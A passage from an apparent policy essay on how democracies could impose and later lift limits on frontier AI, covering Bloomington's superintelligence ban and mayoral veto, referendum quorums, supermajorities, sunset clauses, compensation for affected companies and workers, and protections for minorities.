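The council passed his new resolution 9–0 on 10 June 2026. Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges federal representatives to restrict the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would match and then surpass humans in every domain, unless somebody can guarantee that it poses no extinction risk. It also calls for international agreements and asks other local governments to join in. The resolution's only binding requirement was that the city clerk send copies to the president, the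 governor and members of Congress.

In October Rollo introduced a binding ordinance to prohibit anyone from distributing or deploying superintelligence within the city, with fines of up to $2,500 a day for a continuing violation. The council passed it 7–0 on 4 November, with two members absent. The ordinance did not cover training, so a developer could have built a superintelligent system nearby without violating it until someone in Bloomington got access. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) describes the ban as a temporary measure to fill the gap left by the state and federal governments.

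Rollo admitted that the city could not currently enforce the ban and that OpenAI would hardly notice the fines. He hoped that hundreds of cities would copy it and force higher levels of government to respond. In Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, called the ban "well intentioned, but likely to accomplish virtually nothing". He compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong", and suggested that the city write rules for things it controls, such as police cameras and its own technology purchases.

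As introduced, the ordinance could be repealed only if scientists agreed with 99.9999% certainty that superintelligence was safe and more than 95% of registered voters approved. Reports conflict on whether the voter requirement survived. RedState (2026), a conservative site, reported that the council had passed both conditions, and that the ban could expire if Indiana adopted a suitable law. Indiana Public Media reported that the council had removed the 95% requirement, along with possible fines for users. The broadcaster is probably right, because it describes the specific changes, and Askins (2026), in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, confirms that the council adopted several amendments before the final vote. Neither account of the amendments mentions a change to the scientific condition.

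The original voter condition was practically impossible to meet, because the share of registered voters who approve a repeal can never exceed turnout. If 94% of registered voters took part and all of them approved, the repeal would still fail. At 96% turnout, it would need about 99% of the votes cast. Australia fines people who don't vote, and its turnout is still only around 90%. Registers also include people who have moved away, which matters in a city with many students. According to RedState, Indiana law lets a city hold an election only if the state legislature has expressly authorised it, so Bloomington might have been unable to hold the vote at all.

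Mayor Kerry Thomson announced on 19 November that she would not sign the ordinance. WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026) prints her statement in full. She accepted that the risks deserve serious consideration but asked how the city would identify a violation, and under what authority. She found the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling" and worried that the ordinance could discourage local investment. The night before, Rollo had told the council that his ban did not apply to anything local businesses or the university were using.

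Thomson could have vetoed the ordinance without giving reasons, because an Indiana mayor who does nothing for ten days vetoes an ordinance by default. By contrast, a bill that a US president leaves unsigned for ten days normally becomes law if Congress is in session. The council could try to override the veto on 2 December, for which it needed six of its nine members' votes, but it is unclear whether it did. Rollo said after the veto that he was still optimistic about agreeing a version Thomson would sign.

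The override rule counts absent and abstaining members as no votes. The five supporters of an earlier resolution against a pipeline were too few to override a veto until two of the four abstainers changed their votes (The B Square Bulletin, *2 change votes, Bloomington city council overrides mayoral veto of anti-pipeline resolution*). The council can override a veto only at its first meeting after the mayor's ten days run out (The B Square Bulletin, *Bloomington council falls short of overriding Thomson veto of seasonal Kirkwood closure*). If the council missed that chance, Rollo would have to start again with a new ordinance.

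### Conditions that somebody could meet

A certainty of 99.9999% allows a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that failures are rarer than that, engineers would need about three million independent trials with no failures. Nobody could do this with superintelligence, because the first failure might be irreversible. Scientists would have to rely on a theoretical argument instead, and they could easily make a mistake in it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when an argument yields a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is flawed may be far larger.

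Other proposals have the same difficulty, although they state their standards in words rather than numbers. Bloomington's June resolution asks for a guarantee. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to hold until AI development can proceed "without these risks", which include misuse and geopolitical instability as well as extinction. Read literally, neither standard allows any risk, so no technology could meet either one. By contrast, the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end once a regulator was operating and had rules in place, regardless of how dangerous the next model looked.

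A usable condition for lifting a limit would name the body that judges the evidence, the tests or arguments it must consider, and the highest risk it may accept. Voters could set the highest acceptable risk when they approved the limit, since that is a question of values, and experts could later judge whether a particular system met it. People would still dispute the risk estimates, but opponents of the limit would know what they had to prove, and supporters could object if officials tried to lift it without that proof.

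Each added condition also makes a limit harder to lift. The Statement on Superintelligence requires both scientific consensus and public buy-in, so the prohibition stays if either is missing. If each condition independently had a one in two chance of being met by a certain date, the chance of both being met would be one in four. That may be the right amount of caution, but people should understand this effect when they choose the conditions.

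### How turnout rules reward staying at home

A turnout quorum is meant to stop a small, unrepresentative group from deciding for everyone. It can require a minimum share of the electorate to vote (a participation quorum) or to vote yes (an approval quorum). Bloomington's original rule was an approval quorum of 95%.

Taiwan uses an approval quorum of 25% of eligible voters. On 23 August 2025 it held a referendum on whether the Maanshan nuclear plant, which had closed in May, should restart once the authorities confirmed that there were no safety concerns. About 4.3 million people voted yes and 1.5 million no. The proposal won 74% of the vote but failed because it needed about five million yes votes, so abstaining had the same effect as voting no.

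In 2018, by contrast, only 59% of voters in a Taiwanese referendum supported repealing a deadline for closing all the country's nuclear plants. Although this proposal was less popular than the one that failed, it passed because local elections on the same day brought far more people to the polls, and nearly 5.9 million of them voted yes. Whoever picks the date of a referendum with a quorum therefore has considerable influence over the result. A government that disliked a cap on AI training could schedule the vote for a date when turnout was likely to be low.

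Under a participation quorum, voting no can help a proposal pass. Suppose 100 people can vote and the quorum is 50. If 30 vote yes and 25 vote no, the proposal passes. If six of the opponents stay at home, only 49 people have voted and the proposal fails. In Italy's 2005 referendum on repealing strict limits on fertility treatment and embryo research, Catholic leaders urged people to abstain. Nearly everyone who voted wanted repeal, but turnout was about 26% against a quorum of 50%, so the limits stayed. Mass abstention also weakens the secret ballot, because neighbours can guess the views of anyone they see at a polling station.

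Either kind of quorum would help AI companies in a vote to impose a limit and the limit's supporters in a vote to lift one. If a legislature is worried about very few voters making an irreversible decision, an approval quorum for lifting a limit is the less harmful choice, because a no vote can never help the measure pass. Holding the referendum alongside a general election would raise turnout more than either kind of quorum, without in effect counting people who forgot to vote as opponents.

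### Majorities of voters and majorities of places

Swiss constitutional amendments need a double majority, meaning more than half of the votes cast nationwide and more than half of the cantons, the states that make up the federation. Twenty cantons have one vote each and six have half a vote, so an amendment must win at least 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. In November 2020 an initiative to make companies liable for abuses abroad won 50.7% of the popular vote but only 8.5 cantonal votes, so it failed. Because the smallest cantons have so few people, roughly a tenth of the electorate could in theory block an amendment.

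Federations use double majorities to reassure their smaller members that a few big cities will not govern them. A ballot on AI might need a similar reassurance if the burden of a limit fell heavily on one region, although giving particular communities a veto raises separate problems. The rule makes little sense for the danger of extinction, which threatens people in every region alike. In a world vote that required a majority of countries, small states with a few per cent of humanity could outvote everyone else on imposing or lifting a ban.

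In 2025, Missouri's legislature proposed a stricter rule, Amendment 4, under which a constitutional amendment proposed by citizens would have needed a majority in every congressional district. Missouri has eight districts, so if turnout were equal across them, about 6% of the state's voters, a little over half of those in one district, could have blocked a proposal that everyone else supported. Voters rejected the rule on 4 August 2026. In November they approved a citizens' amendment that forbids the legislature to require more than a simple majority for initiatives.

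Voters in other states mostly agreed. *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process* (Edwards) reports that voters had defeated four new restrictions by the day after the November election.

| State, 2026 | Proposed rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, August | Majority in every congressional district for citizens' constitutional amendments | Rejected |
| North Dakota, November | 60% for all constitutional amendments | Rejected |
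| South Dakota, November | 60% for all constitutional amendments | Rejected |
| Utah, November | 60% for initiatives that create or raise certain taxes | Rejected |
| Idaho, November | No initiatives to change laws on marijuana and other psychoactive drugs | Rejected |
| California, November | Two thirds for local special-tax initiatives, among other changes | Too close to call on 4 November, with no ahead |
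| North Dakota, June | Constitutional amendments limited to a single subject | Approved |
| Missouri and Montana, November | Stronger constitutional protection for initiatives | Approved |

State legislatures put all five of November's restrictions on the ballot, while citizens proposed both of the protective measures. This pattern suggests that people notice when politicians try to make themselves harder to bypass, though voters don't reject every restriction. They approved 17 of 39 between 2000 and August 2026, by Edwards' count. Because Ohio voters rejected a 60% rule in 2023, the constitutional cap on data centres that Conserve Ohio wants on the 2027 ballot would need only a simple majority.

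A majority can make it harder for later majorities to act. In 2006, about 58% of Florida voters approved a rule requiring 60% for future constitutional amendments, a threshold the rule itself did not reach. In 2024, an amendment to protect abortion rights won 57% there and failed.

### Binding later majorities

Florida's rule is a form of entrenchment, which makes something harder to change than ordinary law. Uber and the other companies behind Proposition 22 in California used it too. The legislature can amend their measure only by a seven-eighths vote of each chamber, and only in ways consistent with its purpose. An AI company could draft a weak limit with the same protection and present the high threshold as a safeguard.

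Ordinary legislation often fails to entrench a rule. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that one legislature can generally repeal what an earlier one enacted. A later council in Bloomington could probably have deleted the 95% clause by an ordinary vote and then repealed the ban. Lawmakers who want to bind their successors usually need a constitution or a treaty, and a treaty binds the state only while it remains a party.

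Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind later ones. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it but not control its future use, and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that property and government would be insecure if laws kept expiring, and that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens.

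The political theorist Jon Elster once compared constitutions to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He largely gave up the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), because constitution-makers are often tying up other people. A public that had just survived an AI disaster might lock in a strict ban with a definition of superintelligence that proved useless within five years, and leave the next generation unable to fix it.

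Jefferson's argument against binding later majorities is weaker in one respect for frontier AI, because later majorities can repeal a limit but cannot undo the release of a system that has escaped human control. A simple majority that lifts a limit may therefore bind its successors more tightly than one that entrenches it. This supports making a limit somewhat harder to lift than to impose, provided that the danger is real and the limit reduces it. It does not support a threshold that nobody could reach, which would take the decision away from later majorities just as completely.

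Lawmakers can also delay a majority's decision without letting a minority block it. In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules give some citizens' votes more weight than others', and that delays and repeated deliberation can protect constitutions better. A law limiting AI could require two simple-majority votes, a year apart, to lift the limit. People who had changed their minds after an attractive product launch would have time to reconsider, and a majority that still wanted to lift the limit a year later could do so.

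### Sunset clauses, reviews and repeal

| How the limit ends | If nobody acts | Who has to organise | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The limit ends on a set date | Its supporters | Opponents stall until it lapses |
| Scheduled review and vote | Depends on the default in the text | Officials, by a set date | Officials postpone the review or treat it as a formality |
| Lifting by the original procedure | The limit continues | Its opponents | The limit outlives its purpose |

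Cities with temporary moratoriums on data centres have already tried the first option, with mixed results. KJRH's *Council extends data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Tulsa's council voted unanimously on 2 December to extend its moratorium to 31 March, after seven speakers all supported it. NewsChannel 5's *Nashville data center moratorium ends as Metro Council advances new regulation* reports that Nashville's six-month pause expired while community groups were asking for more time. Nashville's council had, though, passed rules over the summer on where companies can build data centres and how large they can be. The day before its deadline, Minneapolis had a majority for new limits but no agreement with the mayor.

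A sunset clause can end a law that most people still support. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in 2004 although polls suggested that most Americans wanted to keep it. The risk would be greater with a limit on frontier AI, because developers could buy chips and prepare a large training run while they waited for it to expire. A short sunset suits an emergency measure that no electorate has approved much better than it suits a permanent safety rule.

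Reviews allow a limit to be reconsidered without letting it lapse by accident. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, which made the treaty more stable but removed the deadline that had given countries without nuclear weapons some bargaining power over those with them. An AI agreement could avoid losing that bargaining power by requiring a review every few years and a published answer each time on whether the limit should stay.

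Using the same procedure to lift a limit as to impose it is the simplest rule and probably the fairest, since a majority of voters can reverse an earlier majority's decision. Its weakness is that a limit can stay in place through inertia. Switzerland's crop moratorium shows how long a limit can last once its supporters no longer have to win a public vote, and campaigners who want to lift one might need half a million signatures to get a question on the ballot.

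The best arrangement for a frontier training limit would probably keep it in force by default, so that a deadlocked legislature could not end it by failing to act. Every two or three years, independent experts would assess the limit against a risk level that voters had approved. If they found that the standard had been met, repeal would automatically go to a vote, without opponents having to collect signatures. Two simple majorities a year apart would be enough to lift the limit.

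Much would depend on who appointed the experts. A president who wanted the limit gone could choose people likely to approve the next system, while one who wanted to keep it could leave posts vacant so that the experts could never issue a finding. The text could reduce both risks by splitting appointments among different institutions, setting a deadline for each assessment, and letting a court order or stop the vote if officials ignored the procedure.

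## Protecting minorities and those who bear the cost of a limit

Even a limit that wins by a wide margin and that a later majority can lift may put most of its burden on a few people. Patients could wait longer for treatments that a more capable model would have helped find. If companies stopped needing new data centres, builders and electricians in a town like Port Washington would lose work, and the town would lose tax revenue it had counted on.

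Small developers rarely have enough chips to exceed a cap, so a cap would harm them less directly. Many adapt large open models from richer companies, and those models would improve more slowly under a cap. Reporting rules also cost a ten-person firm a bigger share of its budget than they cost Google. Companies that had already bought chips, land and power for larger training runs could still use them to run existing models, but probably at a lower profit.

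A cap on new training runs leaves existing models with their owners, so governments without a frontier laboratory, such as Brazil's or Nigeria's, have a different worry. They might be promising never to build something that American and Chinese companies already have.

Unlike children or future generations, all these people and governments have a vote or a seat at the negotiations. They may simply lose.

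### Losing a vote and losing a right

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) argues that losing a vote is not tyranny by itself. He calls the people who voted for the losing side the decisional minority, and the people whose rights are at stake the topical minority. On his account, a majority has tyrannised you only if its decision was wrong about somebody's rights and you belong to the group it wronged. He worries most when the two minorities coincide, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and black legislators vote against it.

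An engineer who opposes a training cap because she thinks the danger is imaginary, and who has no personal stake in the outcome, belongs only to the decisional minority. A man with motor neurone disease who votes for the cap belongs only to the topical minority. If he votes against it and loses, he belongs to both minorities, but he still has to show that the cap violates a right.

In the United States, a patient who challenged a limit on AI development in court would probably lose. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a federal appeals court held that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs that the regulator has not approved. A patient's claim to the products of a model that nobody has trained is weaker, because the drugs in that case already existed.

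Someone who publishes open models may have a better case. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of appeals judges treated encryption source code as protected speech and ruled against the government's licensing rules. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules, so the question stayed open. A government defending a limit could argue that a model's weights are closer to a machine than to source code, which people read.

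Some decisions should not be made by majority vote. Waldron credits the philosopher Ronald Dworkin with persuading him that passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on who goes overboard, although they may fairly vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. A cap on every developer is a general rule, while a ballot measure to close one named company would be much closer to voting on who goes overboard.

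### What courts can add

Under a bill of rights, judges can strike down a limit that a majority has approved. Waldron thinks they usually shouldn't. He points out that Supreme Court justices also decide by majority, but they represent nobody. Where elections work and people take rights seriously, he argues, judicial review therefore gives a few people's views on a disputed right more weight than everyone else's. He makes an exception for minorities that face prejudice and cannot protect themselves in ordinary politics.

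Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies that courts need not be better than legislatures at defining rights for judicial review to be justified. He would let either body block any law that might reasonably be thought to violate a fundamental right. If both have to approve a law, fewer violations get through, but some laws that violate no rights are blocked too.

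Douglas Rae's objection to unanimity rules applies here too, since a second veto protects people from what a government does to them but not from what it lets companies do. Courts do occasionally order a government to act. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court told the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, because the state has a duty to protect the right to life. A similar ruling on AI would require judges to decide whose estimate of the danger to believe.

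Judges can suspend a law while they consider a challenge, and six months without a cap might be long enough for a company to finish a training run that the cap forbids. To prevent this, a legislature could try to limit the courts to awarding money until they reach a final judgment.

### Compensation, and Germany's nuclear exit

German courts have decided what a state owes companies when it shuts down a dangerous technology. A 2002 law capped how much more electricity each nuclear plant could produce. In December 2010 parliament extended the plants' lives by 12 years on average. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan three months later, parliament cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates, and energy companies sued.

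In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. It held that the closures were not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the plants. It also held that parliament had especially wide freedom to regulate a high-risk technology and could respond to a change in how the public saw the risk, even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger.

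The companies won on two points. First, two of them could not use up their 2002 allowances before the closing dates, although parliament had granted those allowances to compensate for the original phase-out. Second, the state had to address investments from between 8 December 2010 and 16 March 2011, when its own policy had encouraged them. The court even heard complaints from two firms wholly or half owned by the Swedish state, because they had no other effective way to challenge the statute.

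By this standard, a company would have a strong claim after a cap if it had expanded because a new law encouraged it to, weeks before the legislature reversed that law, and a weak claim if it had bought chips because the AI market was booming. Lawyers for American developers would presumably cite Trump's promise to the UN to encourage superintelligence, but a speech is a weaker basis for a claim than the act of parliament on which the German court relied.

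Compensation can also encourage the behaviour that a limit is meant to stop. If companies expect to be repaid for chips they can no longer use, they have less reason to hold off buying them while a cap is under debate. A law could exclude anything bought after a fixed date from compensation, much as the German court excluded investments made after the government announced its nuclear moratorium.

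The money took a decade to arrive, a delay that large utilities could withstand but a laid-off electrician could not. The companies' claims came to about €19 billion, according to a German newspaper report cited by Clean Energy Wire. Parliament had until June 2018 to correct the law, but in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court found that it still had not done so. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion.

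Help for workers and regions needs its own budget from the start. When Germany decided to stop burning coal, it promised the coal regions up to €40 billion over almost two decades. A US programme begun in 1962 helped workers who lost their jobs to imports, but it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022 because Congress had not renewed it. A town that accepted a limit on AI training in return for a programme like this would be relying on every later Congress to keep funding it.

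### Exemptions for medicine and small developers

An exemption would help patients more than money, which is a poor substitute for a treatment. How much they need an exemption depends on the cap. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train by one estimate, too little to require even monitoring under the draft by Scher and colleagues. ESM3, a 2024 model that can design new proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the same draft would have forbidden it.

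An exemption for any model with a medical purpose would be far too easy to claim, because a general model that can read scans would qualify even though it may also be able to write malicious code. Restricting the exemption to models trained only on biological data would exclude most chatbots, but some biological models might help people design pathogens.

A narrower arrangement could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets each country hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical, research and protective purposes, subject to inspection. An AI agreement could similarly give each country a fixed budget of computation for approved medical projects. Somebody would still have to choose the projects, and researchers whose disease narrowly missed selection would feel that they had lost twice, first because of the limit and then because others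 were exempted from it.

Any high computation threshold already exempts small developers. Exempting them from all reporting as well would be risky, because a large company could split its work among subsidiaries that each looked small. Counting the computation of connected firms together would prevent most of this evasion.

### Notice, a hearing and an appeal

The Aarhus Convention of 1998, which covers environmental decisions in Europe and parts of Central Asia, is a good model for consulting people who deserve to be heard but not to decide. Authorities must tell the affected public about certain projects early, while all options are still open, take account of their comments, and publish the decision with reasons. People can then ask a court or another independent body to review the decision, and the review must not be prohibitively expensive. The public has no veto, so an authority may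 still approve a project that many people oppose.

An agency running a training cap could follow the same steps whenever it changed a threshold or refused a licence. Abiri asks for something similar from companies that exercise power through AI: accessible ways to challenge a decision, impartial review and effective redress. He adds that redress should correct faulty rules as well as individual outcomes. If a university laboratory proved that the agency was measuring computation wrongly, other laboratories should not have to prove it again.

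Hearings take time, so they favour those who can afford to attend. A large developer could send lawyers to every session, while a patients' group might have only one volunteer. Canada pays some members of the public to take part in environmental assessments, and an AI agency could do the same. A limit should also stay in force during any appeal, because otherwise developers would have a reason to appeal every limit just to delay it.

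### Consent and vetoes for particular places

Indigenous peoples have a stronger formal claim. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), states should consult them to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them or approving projects on their land. "Free" means without coercion, "prior" means before the decision, and "informed" means that people know what they are agreeing to. The declaration is not a binding treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether states must obtain consent or only make a real attempt to get it. The wording is firmest on relocation, which requires consent.

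In 2013, after a ruling by India's Supreme Court, twelve village councils in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha voted on a planned bauxite mine near a mountain sacred to the Dongria Kondh people. All twelve rejected the mine, and the national government then refused to approve it. A people asked to host a data centre, or a mine that supplies one, could claim the same right to a vote. A cap on AI training would rarely support such a claim, because it doesn't take anyone's land.

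Towns and states sometimes get a veto too. Finland's nuclear law lets a municipality refuse a waste repository, and Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 to accept one in 2000. In the United States, a 1982 law let a state object to a national nuclear waste site but allowed Congress to override the objection by simple majorities. Nevada's governor objected to the site at Yucca Mountain in 2002, and Congress overrode him within months. Nevada kept fighting, and the repository has never opened. A veto that can be overridden may therefore save little time compared with one that can't.

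These vetoes work because a refusal affects only one site. If Eurajoki had said no, Finland could have looked elsewhere. But if a town could opt out of a national training cap, every developer the cap restricted would want to move there. Communities can reasonably hold a veto over what others build on their land, but not over whether a safety rule applies inside their borders.

### A share for countries without laboratories

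Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. India never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory. A country that gave up frontier AI for a vague promise of shared benefits could likewise expect to be left waiting for those benefits.

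The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer countries paid their agreed additional costs. China and India joined soon after the fund was set up. An AI treaty could offer access to approved models, cheap computation for hospitals and universities, and a share in the results of medical projects. Extra time to comply would be a bad idea for AI, because developers could move to the countries that had it. Access to models also must not include weights that could be misused.

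Power over the treaty is harder to share. Scher and colleagues make a global AI project one condition for ending their proposed limit. Finke notes that any state whose participation was required would gain considerable influence over whether the limit stayed. He suggests letting a chosen group of signatories approve the move to the next phase. That prevents one government from delaying the others, but if the group consisted of countries with laboratories, countries without them would again have no say.

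### Counting stakes as well as heads

Suppose 100 people vote on a limit from which 70 would each gain 1 unit and the other 30 would each lose 5. It passes 70 to 30. The winners gain 70 units in total and the losers lose 150, so even if the winners handed over everything they had gained, the losers would still be 80 units short.

If the limit costs each loser only 2 units, the total loss is 60. Each winner can pay 6/7 of a unit to cover that loss and keep 1/7, which leaves the losers no worse off. The vote is still 70 to 30, so the vote alone doesn't show whether compensation is possible.

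One response is to give people power over a decision in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose from it, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) advocate for all decisions in *Democracy and Proportionality*. They prove that if votes are weighted this way and everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the greater total benefit always wins. A vote is still necessary because the weights measure how much a decision matters to each person, not which option is better for them.

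Quadratic voting is meant to get the same result without an official who assigns weights. Voters buy votes, and *v* votes cost *v*², so each extra vote costs more than the last. If each vote raises your chance of winning by *q*, and winning is worth *u* to you, you do best to buy *qu*/2 votes. Someone with five times as much at stake therefore buys five times as many. *Voting Squared*, by the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, presents the method as a remedy for majorities that impose large losses on a minority for small gains.

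| Voting rule | Limit costs 30 people 5 units each | Limit costs 30 people 2 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes, 70 to 30 | Passes, 70 to 30 |
| Votes weighted by stakes | Fails, 70 to 150 | Passes, 70 to 60 |
| Quadratic voting, equal wealth | Fails, 70 to 150 | Passes, 70 to 60 |
| Quadratic voting with money, if the 30 are richer and pay twice as much per unit | Fails, 70 to 300 | Fails, 70 to 120 |

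The quadratic voting figures are the ratio of votes on each side. The last row shows the result if voters pay with money. A rich person gives up less by spending $100 than a poor person does, so the rich buy more votes for the same stake. In the second case, the 30 would defeat the limit if they were willing to pay just 17% more per unit than the 70. Returning the proceeds to everyone equally would not change that. This weakness is serious because many of the people with the most money to lose from an AI limit are investors.

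The usual remedy is to give everyone the same number of credits, which they can spend only on votes. This works only when people divide their credits among several questions. If there is only one question and the credits have no other use, everyone spends all of them and the result is an ordinary majority vote. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020) tested quadratic voting and a related method, storable votes, on two samples of Californians, using four initiatives prepared for the 2016 ballot. Both methods sometimes let the minority win, and both increased the researchers' measure of total welfare. However, the participants were not deciding the real outcome, and no campaign was trying to make them exaggerate.

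Exaggeration is the main problem for any rule that uses stakes. In the second case, the 30 could defeat the limit by convincing officials that they would each lose 2.4 units instead of 2. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not rely on people's own claims about their stakes. They define a stake as an effect on someone's real interests, so feeling strongly about an issue gives no one extra power. Measuring those interests requires a theory of justice, and they allow that theory to give priority to people who are badly off. If the 30 were seriously ill and their losses counted for a fifth more, the limit would fail by 72 to 70 even if they each lost only 2 units.

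Ignoring stakes can also lead to bad decisions. If the 30 lost a million units each, the majority would still win by 70 to 30. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, point out that without information about what voters stand to gain or lose, there is no limit to how bad the winning option can be. They show that weighting voters by their stakes limits how bad it can be.

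On frontier AI, however, officials could not assign the weights without first judging how large the risk of extinction is, the question that divides the voters. If the risk is substantial, everyone has about the same enormous stake, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle supports one person, one vote. If the risk is negligible, patients and investors have far more at stake than anyone else, and under the principle they should get extra votes.

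Others object to unequal votes in principle. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny: "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say." The article defends unequal weights where stakes differ, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal power shows disrespect when it lets people with little at stake overrule those with a lot. Supporters of weighting also disagree about the method. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, want a person's weight in each decision to depend only on how much that decision affects her. A fixed allowance of credits fails this test, because a worker threatened by three measures has to spread her credits more thinly than a neighbour threatened by one.

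### Northern Ireland and Colombia

On 22 May 1998, people on both sides of the Irish border voted on the Good Friday Agreement, which was meant to end three decades of violence in Northern Ireland. Unionists, most of them Protestant, wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, most of them Catholic, wanted a united Ireland. In Northern Ireland, 71% of voters approved the agreement, as did 94% in the Republic. Because the votes took place on the same day, neither electorate had to commit before the other.

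Northern Ireland's vote needed only a simple majority, so unionists had no veto. Surveys suggest that almost all Catholics and a little over half of Protestants voted yes. Protection for each community came afterwards in the new Assembly, where certain decisions need cross-community support. They pass with a majority of all members voting, including a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists, or with 60% overall, including at least 40% of each group.

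The agreement also let 30 members demand a cross-community vote on almost anything, through a "petition of concern". In 2015 a narrow majority of the Assembly supported same-sex marriage, but the largest unionist party used a petition to block it, although the measure threatened neither community as such. The parties agreed in 2020 that a petition should need support from at least two of them, and a 2022 act made this law. Members who call themselves neither unionist nor nationalist still count for less in a cross-community vote. An AI treaty that names today's affected groups could likewise give less weight to people outside those groups.

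In Colombia's 2016 peace referendum, the people with the most at stake were outvoted. On 2 October, voters rejected an agreement between the government and the FARC guerrillas by 50.2% to 49.8%, a margin of about 54,000 votes out of nearly 13 million. Many of the places that had suffered most from the war voted yes. In Bojayá, where a FARC bomb killed scores of people sheltering in a church in 2002, about 96% voted yes. Medellín and much of the interior voted no.

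Giving slightly more weight to votes from the places worst hit by the war might have reversed the narrow result of Colombia's 2016 peace referendum. But the war had driven millions of people from their homes, and officials would have had to decide whether the extra weight applied to someone who had fled from one of those places to Medellín. Many "no" voters were also victims, and they objected that guerrilla leaders who confessed to grave crimes could avoid prison and enter politics.

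The two sides renegotiated the agreement within weeks. They accepted many of the opposition's proposals, including a requirement that the FARC list its assets and use them for reparations, but kept the terms on prison and politics largely intact. President Juan Manuel Santos sent the new text to Congress instead of the voters. Opponents refused to take part, and the Senate approved it 75 to 0 and the lower house 130 to 0. Sending it to Congress was probably legal, because the Constitutional Court had ruled before the referendum that the result would bind only the president. Opponents still said Santos had ignored the voters, and in 2018 one of them, Iván Duque, won the presidency.

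A government that lost a referendum on adopting or lifting an AI limit could soften a few clauses and ask the legislature to pass the rest. The law that calls the vote should therefore state how much a rejected text must change before a legislature may adopt it, and whether the revised text must go back to the voters.

### When every affected group can block

If ten groups each had a veto and an independent 90% chance of accepting a limit, the chance of all ten accepting it would be about 35%. Each could also hold out for a better deal, as Buchanan and Tullock warned.

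Poland and Lithuania had an extreme version of this arrangement. From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single deputy could end a session of their joint parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments learned that they needed to bribe only one man. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session produced new laws. An AI company could gain the use of a veto by paying for the campaign of somebody who had one. Drug companies already fund many patients' organisations, often for good reasons, and AI companies could do the same.

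A company could also claim to be the threatened minority, since it is outnumbered and unpopular and the law targets its business. The Supreme Court heard a similar complaint in 1938 from Carolene Products, a company challenging a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat. The Court upheld the ban. In a famous footnote, it suggested that judges should look harder at laws resulting from prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities", because prejudice can shut such groups out of ordinary politics.

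Waldron accepts that exception but warns against extending it to every group that keeps losing. A developer with lobbyists, millions of customers and a chief executive who signs agreements at the White House has not been shut out of politics. It deserves the same protection from unlawful treatment as any other litigant, but it should not be able to veto the limit.

Enforcing a limit could nevertheless harm a minority of the kind the footnote describes. For example, inspectors might suspect Chinese-born researchers of smuggling chips or model weights because of where they were born. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to pursue suspected economic espionage, and ended it in 2022 after complaints of bias. Judges should be able to stop enforcement that targets people for their birthplace, even if most voters approve of it.

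### Who should get a veto, payment or a hearing

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two ways to protect an interest. A property rule means that nobody may take the thing without the owner's consent, so the owner has a veto. A liability rule lets others take it if they pay a price set by a court or another authority. They noted that a liability rule works better when many owners would have to agree, since any of them could hold out. A national AI limit affects millions of people, so by that reasoning most of those who lose from it should receive compensation rather than a veto.

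| Protection | What the claim must show | Likely cases under a training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, held by a court or by the group itself | The state would take something money cannot replace from identifiable people, and their refusal would leave the limit in force for everyone else | Moving an indigenous community to build a facility, or enforcement that targets an ethnic group |
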